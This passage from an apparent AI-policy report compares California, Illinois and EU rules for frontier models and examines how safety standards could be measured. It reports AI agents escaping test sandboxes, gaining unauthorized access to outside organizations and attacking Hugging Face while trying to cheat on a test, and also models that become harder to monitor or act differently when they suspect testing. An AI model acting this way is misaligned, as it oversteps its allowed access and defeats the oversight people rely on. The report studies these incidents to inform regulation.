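The law has some protections for the auditor's independence. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises or take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

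But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as plants did in Gujarat before the reform. SB 315 doesn't even have Gujarat's three-year limit on using the same firm, so an auditor that hopes to keep a valuable client has a reason to call a deviation immaterial. It also doesn't require the random assignment or repeat checks that made Gujarat's auditors more honest. Illinois could add both without deciding how safe a model must be. A second team could repeat some parts of an AI audit more easily than others, and checking whether a developer ran a promised test is one of the easier ones.

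### Enforcement so far

Only California's law was in force in 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came within six weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards at that risk level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

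OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its own experts' judgment.

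Critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion before the release.

SB 53 would have let OpenAI add the condition about autonomy to its framework, publish a justification and release the model on the same day. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the law by failing to edit a document, and editing it would not have made the model any safer. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the allegation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The episode supports the argument for publication, since outsiders found the discrepancy within days by comparing two public documents. It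 also shows how an unclear commitment can protect a company. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's words required. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the model has become public.

The attack on Hugging Face led to much stronger action. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a tougher law might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. In September, the state opened a formal investigation of the attack, and at the end of the month Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*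 (2026) added that the department was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older and broader parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment they could escape, missed signs that they had already escaped, and misled the public about how carefully it was monitoring them. He also alleges that the company did not follow its internal policies.

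According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Since SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt, OpenAI may have had no duty to report most of them. Bonta also claimed that the company obstructed the investigation and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*. If this is true, the state had trouble getting basic facts about failures at a company that SB 53 was supposed to make more transparent.

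OpenAI disputes that it was careless. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), a company spokesperson said the suit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

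The older laws give California stronger remedies than SB 53 does. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. But the state is also asking for any profits from the alleged violations and for orders making OpenAI change how it tests models. To win on nuisance, Bonta will have to persuade a court that OpenAI's inadequate precautions endangered the public. That is close to the reasonable-care judgment that legislators removed when they replaced SB 1047 with SB 53, except that a judge would make it after an attack instead of before a release.

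Four days before Bonta sued, several nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not seek SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can pursue. Their case may be harder to win than the state's, because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show they lost money or property.

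SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish its first summary of reported incidents by January 1, 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. The first Illinois audits won't be done for at least another year after that, and Congress could override the state laws before then.

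## How does the EU combine required steps with a judgment of acceptable risk?

The three state laws let a developer choose how much risk to accept and then hold the developer to its own plan. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must also determine that a model's systemic risks are acceptable before releasing it. The developer applies its own criteria, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can test the model, request changes and, in an extreme case, have the model removed from the European market.

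### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties. It must test the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, sale or use (RGPD, *Article 55*). It must report serious incidents, and it must protect the model and its hardware from attack. The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

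These duties are too broad to specify which tests an engineer should run. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Companies may decline to sign the Code but must still meet the duties. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

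Signing the Code gives a developer a good argument that it has complied with the Act, but the AI Office can still find that the developer completed every step and managed a risk badly. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats compliance with the Code as creating a presumption of compliance with the Act, but Article 55 attaches that presumption to European technical standards.

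### From framework to test results

The first of ten commitments in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is to adopt a safety framework. A developer that has signed the Code must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the top category, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework.

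Under the EU's Code, every framework must describe tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier would require, and when the developer expects to reach the next tier. The developer chooses the tiers and safeguards. At least once a year, it must check whether it followed the framework and whether the framework was adequate. The developer may carry out this review itself, whereas Illinois's auditors will be outsiders but will not have to judge adequacy.

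Next, the developer identifies the model's risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model

The Code lists misalignment and deception among the possible causes of losing control, so a developer can't leave alignment out of its assessment. The developer must also search for other risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights, but it decides which of them the model poses. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, and chooses how many to write and how detailed to make them.

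The developer must then test the model for each risk. The testing methods must be at least state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must also include open-ended testing to find unexpected behavior. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and minimize the risk that the model deceives them. The Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests. Within these limits, the developer chooses what to test and how.

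Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the developer searches early and still cannot find anyone qualified. These testers must not depend on the developer financially, but the developer selects them, so they have the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had.

### Deciding that a risk is acceptable

The developer compares the test results with its own risk tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves after testing or a safeguard fails. The Code does not set the tiers or the size of the margin.

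Two developers could therefore complete the required steps and still treat identical models differently. Suppose both measure hacking ability with the same 100 simulated break-ins, both start their second tier at 50 successes, and both models succeed 42 times. Developer A keeps a margin of 10 successes, so it treats its model as having reached the second tier and adds stronger safeguards. Developer B keeps a margin of 5 and releases its model without them. Each can cite a number to support its decision.

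The Code lets a developer continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the developer has determined that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must take whatever measures are needed, such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This resembles the ban on unreasonably risky releases that legislators dropped in California and New York, except that the developer is the first to judge whether its own release is too risky.

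The value of this condition depends on whether anyone can overrule the developer. Because developers must explain how their criteria ensure that risk is acceptable, the AI Office could object that Developer B's margin is too thin. California would have no basis for that objection under SB 53. But if the AI Office never objected to a developer's criteria, the EU's system would differ from California's mainly in the number of steps and documents.

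Objecting is harder when a developer's choices look purely technical. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) takes an example from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This choice is cautious because counting refusals as failures would make the model look less capable and might place it in a lower risk tier. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway, treating the model's alignment as the main safeguard.

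Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points where developers judge what risk is acceptable, and have every developer explain its choice at each one. This would make a lenient developer easier to spot, though it would not set a minimum level of safety.

### Safeguards and reports

Developer A now has to choose its stronger safeguards. The Code's examples include filtering training data, monitoring what users ask for, and offering the model to vetted customers first. None of these is compulsory, but the safeguards as a whole must be robust against attempts to get around them.

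The rules on security are much more specific. Developers must generally protect their models against several kinds of attacker, including a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The Code lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, strong encryption, and sandboxes, which are isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

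This matches the advice of Schuett and colleagues to be more specific about security than about evaluations, possibly because Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote their paper, was also a vice-chair of the Code's drafting groups.

By the time the model goes on sale, the developer must send the AI Office a model report. The report must justify the decision that the risks are acceptable and describe what would undermine that justification. It must also include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as how it scored. The AI Office can let the developer file the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim version.

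The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the release. A British oil platform could not operate until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The EU's approach avoids making every release wait for a small agency, but officials may find a serious flaw only after millions of people have started using the model. Developers must update the report if their justification weakens, and normally every six months for their most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

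If something goes wrong, the deadline for the first incident report depends on the harm. It runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

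The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These rules cover many incidents that SB 53 leaves out, because a serious cyberattack counts even if nobody is hurt. But a developer that monitors its models poorly gets more time to report. If a developer takes a week to discover an attack, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, it could report 12 days after the attack and still be on time.

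### Models similar to a safe one

A developer can skip some of this work if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

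The new model must meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on simple, up-to-date capability tests must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards or a greater tendency to deceive, that could materially increase the risk.

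The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A smaller version of the coding agent might qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of cyberattacks. For a risk where the model qualifies, the developer doesn't have to use outside evaluators before release or give outside researchers free access to the model afterward. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to update the report every six months.

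This is a sensible way to save money on models well behind the frontier, and it lets experts concentrate on the ones most likely to be dangerous. It works less well for alignment. Simple tests can show that a model is less capable than another, but not that it is more honest. The condition about other differences covers only those that the developer knows about or has reason to suspect, and a developer that tests less may know of fewer. The exemption for older models also means that a reference model may never have gone through the full assessment.

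### The dispute over how prescriptive to be

Throughout the nine months of drafting, people disagreed about how much detail the Code should contain. Technology companies and their trade associations complained that the drafts went beyond the Act and would tie developers to procedures that soon became outdated. Civil society groups thought later drafts gave developers too much discretion.

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required developers to assess four risks and left others, including large-scale discrimination, for them to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that this made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. The final version kept the four compulsory risks and added a structured search for others.

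In many places, the final text also requires "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art" methods rather than specific ones. If one developer finds a better way to detect deception and other experts adopt it, its rivals may have to improve their own methods, which are no longer state of the art. A fixed test protocol would not put this pressure on them. But developers may have less reason to publish a discovery if they expect it to become an obligation for everyone, including themselves. Companies also can't be sure in advance which methods the AI Office will consider good enough.

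Most of the leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

A company gains less by refusing to sign than it would by ignoring a purely voluntary promise, because Article 55 still applies to any model with systemic risk that it sells in the EU. But if the company uses its own methods, the AI Office may have more trouble comparing it with the signatories.

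### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a risk if such an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The Commission can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate.

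Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $30 billion could owe up to $900 million, which is 900 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. This is still less than the $4 billion needed in the two-developer game. The threat of losing access to the European market may deter developers more, if they believe the Commission would carry it out.

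The Commission has only a small staff to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had backed a proposal for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and urged the Commission to pay more and recruit faster, as the UK's AI Security Institute does. The AI Office can also bring in independent experts to evaluate models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). It will probably need them to judge whether developers' risk criteria are adequate.

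On August 24, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also set up tools for complaints and whistleblowers. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the safety questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor the use of models after release. The Commission did not send the requests to every developer, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

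If a company ignores the Commission's first request, the Commission can fine it only after it fails to answer a second. This gives developers a chance to cooperate, but a slow exchange of letters benefits a company that will release its next model in a few months.

### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The first hard cases came from two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The two OpenAI models involved were trying to cheat on a test they were taking, according to Stan. OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. In the other set, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations.

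Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), which draws on Euronews' reporting. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from testing.

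Some lawyers think the EU AI Act does not cover tests of unreleased models. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act does not apply to models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Testing an unreleased model is part of developing it, so on this reading a developer could run a dangerous test carelessly without breaching the Act.

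The wording of Article 55 supports the opposite view, because it requires developers to address risks that stem from a model's development. The lawyers could reply that this duty begins only when the developer puts the model on the market. But according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service normally counts as having put the model on the market. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Everyday internal use could therefore bring such a model under the Act, though testing a system may not count as putting it into service.

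The Commission's case is strongest if a version of the model was already on sale in the EU. Stan described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If customers could already use it, OpenAI would have to argue that the tested version was a different model, but the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model for most purposes. The case is weakest if the model never went on sale, though the Commission could still ask whether the incident exposed problems in how the developer secures and monitors its other models.

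The answer matters a lot for alignment because a model can escape, sabotage research or attack outsiders before any customer has used it, and developers usually test their most capable models internally first. If the Act applies to a model only once it is on sale, a developer can complete every required step before release and still take too few precautions during the months of internal testing, when the risk of losing control may be greatest.

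The Commission has been firm in public. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But more than two months later, the Commission was still gathering information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarized a report that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

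Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote to EU leaders urging the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify developers' claims about test results and computing power, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

### Who inside the company can stop a release?

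A developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable also depends on who makes it. A head of product who will miss a sales target by delaying a launch has a reason to accept more risk. Commitment 8 of the Code addresses this by requiring developers to assign four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages risk
- managing the risks themselves
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them
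- assuring the board that the arrangements are adequate

The Code describes one way to assign responsibility for risk that it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. A separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do so and may not also run research or product development. An internal audit team reports to the board on whether the system works. Developers that want certainty can follow this arrangement, and others can organize themselves differently if they can justify the choice.

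The commitment also requires a developer's management to make sure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on October 28, 2026, explains how to interpret the commitment. It analyzes the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning the four responsibilities.

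An inspector can check an organization chart, a budget and meeting minutes far more easily than the quality of a researcher's judgment. These records could also reveal some corner-cutting, such as moving safety researchers to a product launch, but not whether a chief risk officer with the power to object to a release would do so when a rival is about to launch a better model.

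## How could a performance standard for model behavior be written and measured?

The EU's Code of Practice leaves each developer to write its own criteria for acceptable risk. A legislature that wanted to decide for itself how much risk is acceptable could write the standard in four main forms.

| Form | What someone measures | Who could set the level | What remains a matter of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
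| Risk limit: severe harm must be less likely than a set probability | Nothing directly, since experts have to estimate the probability | Legislature or regulator | The estimate |
| Test limit: the model may misbehave in at most a set share of scenarios | The share of scenarios with misbehavior | Regulator | Which scenarios to use, what counts as misbehavior, and what the score means for ordinary use |
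| Capability limit: developers may not pass a set level until they have adequate safeguards | The model's capability | Regulator, or developers by agreement | Which safeguards are adequate |
| Safety case: the developer must argue, with evidence, that risk is acceptably low | Whatever the argument relies on | The regulator that accepts or rejects it | Whether the argument holds |

### Limiting the probability of severe harm

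The best-known risk limit comes from aviation. US regulators require any failure that would be catastrophic to be extremely improbable, which their guidance defines as about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure from accident records. Airliners had suffered roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems had caused about a tenth of those accidents, or one per 10 million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

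No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This method doesn't work for software, because programming errors don't occur at a known rate the way failures from wear do, and two copies of a program contain the same errors. For flight software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model, regulators therefore replace the one-in-a-billion standard with required development and testing procedures. These are stricter where an error would be more serious.

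Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, drew on other industries to ask how AI developers could use risk limits. Companies did not seem to use them, and where they had decided what was too dangerous to release, they had defined it by capability. A developer could use a risk limit directly, by estimating a model's risk and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, by using the limit to help choose a capability threshold and then relying on capability tests to decide about each model. Koessler and colleagues recommend mainly indirect use until risk estimates become more reliable. They think regulators should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk.

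Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model enables a biological attack that kills more than 50 people. If ten people a year seriously attempt such an attack, the standard would allow the model to raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. No experiment could detect an increase that small, so the regulator would have to use a cruder capability threshold, such as requiring that the model give novices no measurable help on a set of laboratory tasks.

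The risk limit would still be useful, because it gives a reason for the threshold and for changing it. If the number of likely attackers rose to 100, the model could safely give each of them only a tenth as much help. But experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the number of attackers, or about how well laboratory tasks predict a real attack.

Choosing the acceptable level is a political decision, and other industries offer precedents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 per year. Legislators might want a lower limit for AI, because the worst accidents could kill far more people. They could also weigh the risk against a model's benefits, as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would.

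### How many clean tests are enough?

A test limit requires less guesswork because an inspector can count failures. But it takes many tests to show that a failure is rare.

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent. Its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5 percent. So if a model passes all 3,000 tests, either its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 or it had luck that would occur at most one time in 20. Statisticians call 1 in 1,000 the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. When a model passes all *n* tests, the bound is about 3/*n*.

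The table shows what this means for a model that people use a million times a day. The costs are based on an assumed price of $10 per test.

| Highest failure rate allowed | Clean tests needed | Failures still possible in use | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day | $3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 a day | $30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day | $30 million |
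| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 every 1,000 days | $30 billion |

A thousand failures a day might be tolerable if each is a coding agent wrongly reporting that it ran a test, but would not be if each is an agent disabling its monitoring. A limit on failures in tests can therefore work well for common, minor misbehavior, but developers cannot use tests alone to show that a model meets a standard like aviation's.

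A law also has to specify who bears the risk of an unlucky result. Consider the 1 percent cap on deception from the start of this report, tested on 1,000 scenarios. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 percent will deceive in 10 scenarios on average, but by chance it will exceed 10 about 42 percent of the time. If the developer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 percent, the model can pass with at most 4 deceptions. If the regulator has to show with the same confidence that the true rate is above 1 percent, the model can pass with up to 15.

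Putting the burden on the developer is safer, but it rejects some good models. Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 uses and the regulator requires 3,000 tests without a failure. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses, half as often as the limit allows, would still be rejected 78 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, a developer would need a model that fails only once in about 58,000 uses. The regulator could instead allow 5 failures in about 10,500 tests, which supports the same limit and would reject the good model 43 percent of the time.

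### Similar tests and unfamiliar situations

These calculations assume that the tests are independent, but test writers often create one scenario and then vary the names, files and wording. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 30 variations on each of 100 situations. If the model behaves the same way in every variation of a given situation, the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent. If the correlation between variations is 0.5, a standard correction gives the equivalent of 194 independent tests and a bound of about 1.5 percent.

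Failures in real use aren't independent either. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a change to a popular software tool could trigger the same failure in thousands of copies. An average of ten failures a day over a year could mean ten every day, or 3,650 in one afternoon and none the rest of the year. The second pattern could be much more dangerous, especially if the failures add up to something no single copy could do.

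A bigger problem is that test results apply only to the kinds of situation tested. Suppose 1 percent of a model's million daily uses involve something the tests left out, such as negotiating with another company's AI agent, and the model misbehaves in 5 percent of those. It will misbehave 500 times a day in these uses even if it has passed 3 million tests on everything else, and running more of the same tests would not reveal the problem.

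Researchers cannot yet predict how a model will behave in a new situation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalize, meaning how they apply what they learned in training to new circumstances. He thinks such a theory is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. In his example, from the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against tricking people into helping them but broke other limits on their actions. The agents might have passed a regulator's test that checked only whether they would trick people.

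A regulator can reduce this problem by drawing scenarios from records of real use and updating them often. It can also require developers to keep counting failures after release. A model used a million times a day provides 3 million observations in three days, so the sample is large enough. But someone has to notice the failures, and some may have done harm by then.

### What pass mark could a regulator defend?

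A recent test by Anthropic produced numbers a regulator could use. It measured how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used credentials or files from outside it, as reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent, and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39 percent.

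The improvement since Mythos 5 is large enough to detect with a few dozen scenarios. But a tester would need roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model to reliably detect the difference between 3.1 and 3.3 percent, so a regulator shouldn't treat Mythos 5.2 as safer than Opus 5.5 on this evidence.

A pass mark of 5 percent would let both newer models through and stop Mythos 5. The regulator could defend it by pointing out that developers can already meet it. Governments often set pollution limits this way, based on what the best available equipment achieves. The pass mark would stop developers from releasing models that are much worse than existing ones, but it wouldn't show that 5 percent is safe.

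To show that, the regulator would need to know how often the model has a chance to misbehave in ordinary use. Most uses don't offer a model a way out of its sandbox, so the regulator couldn't predict the number of incidents by multiplying 3.1 percent by a million daily uses. If 1 in 10,000 uses did offer a way out, the model would have 100 opportunities a day. If a monitor then stopped 90 percent of its attempts, Mythos 5.2 would succeed about once every three days, and Mythos 5 about four times a day.

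If the regulator will tolerate one successful attempt a week, the pass mark should be about 1.4 percent, which Mythos 5.2 would fail. But if only 1 use in 100,000 offers an opportunity, the pass mark rises to 14 percent. The right pass mark therefore depends on how often agents have such opportunities and how many attempts monitors miss. The test doesn't measure either, but developers could collect the data. A regulator could set a provisional pass mark of 5 percent while requiring developers to report both figures.

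Even then, the test might overstate or understate the real rate. A weakened sandbox may give a model more opportunities to misbehave than it would normally have. But Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, so it may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. In a single percentage, all incidents would also count equally. Reading a stray file is much less serious than using an administrator's password to attack another company, so a regulator might set a separate and much lower limit for the worst actions.

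### Limiting capability until safeguards exist

A capability limit removes the need to measure how often a model misbehaves, but it also restricts models that would have behaved well.

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits of this kind for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on a series of thresholds and to pass each one only after showing that they have enough safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

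Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. They say OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. A government would need all three to enforce their proposal as a performance standard.

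They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens, perplexity is

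exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*), where *n* = *N*.

If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given four possible tokens equal probability each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and later below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

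This measure has an advantage over the computing thresholds in current laws, because a more efficient way to pretrain a model will lower the loss but may not change the amount of computing. Choosing a limit is still hard. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

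### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

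In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's reply, puts their losses between 0.902 and 0.904. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but a capability score of only 137. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

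A limit on loss could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading developers' models follow the same pattern, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since developers under a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving models.

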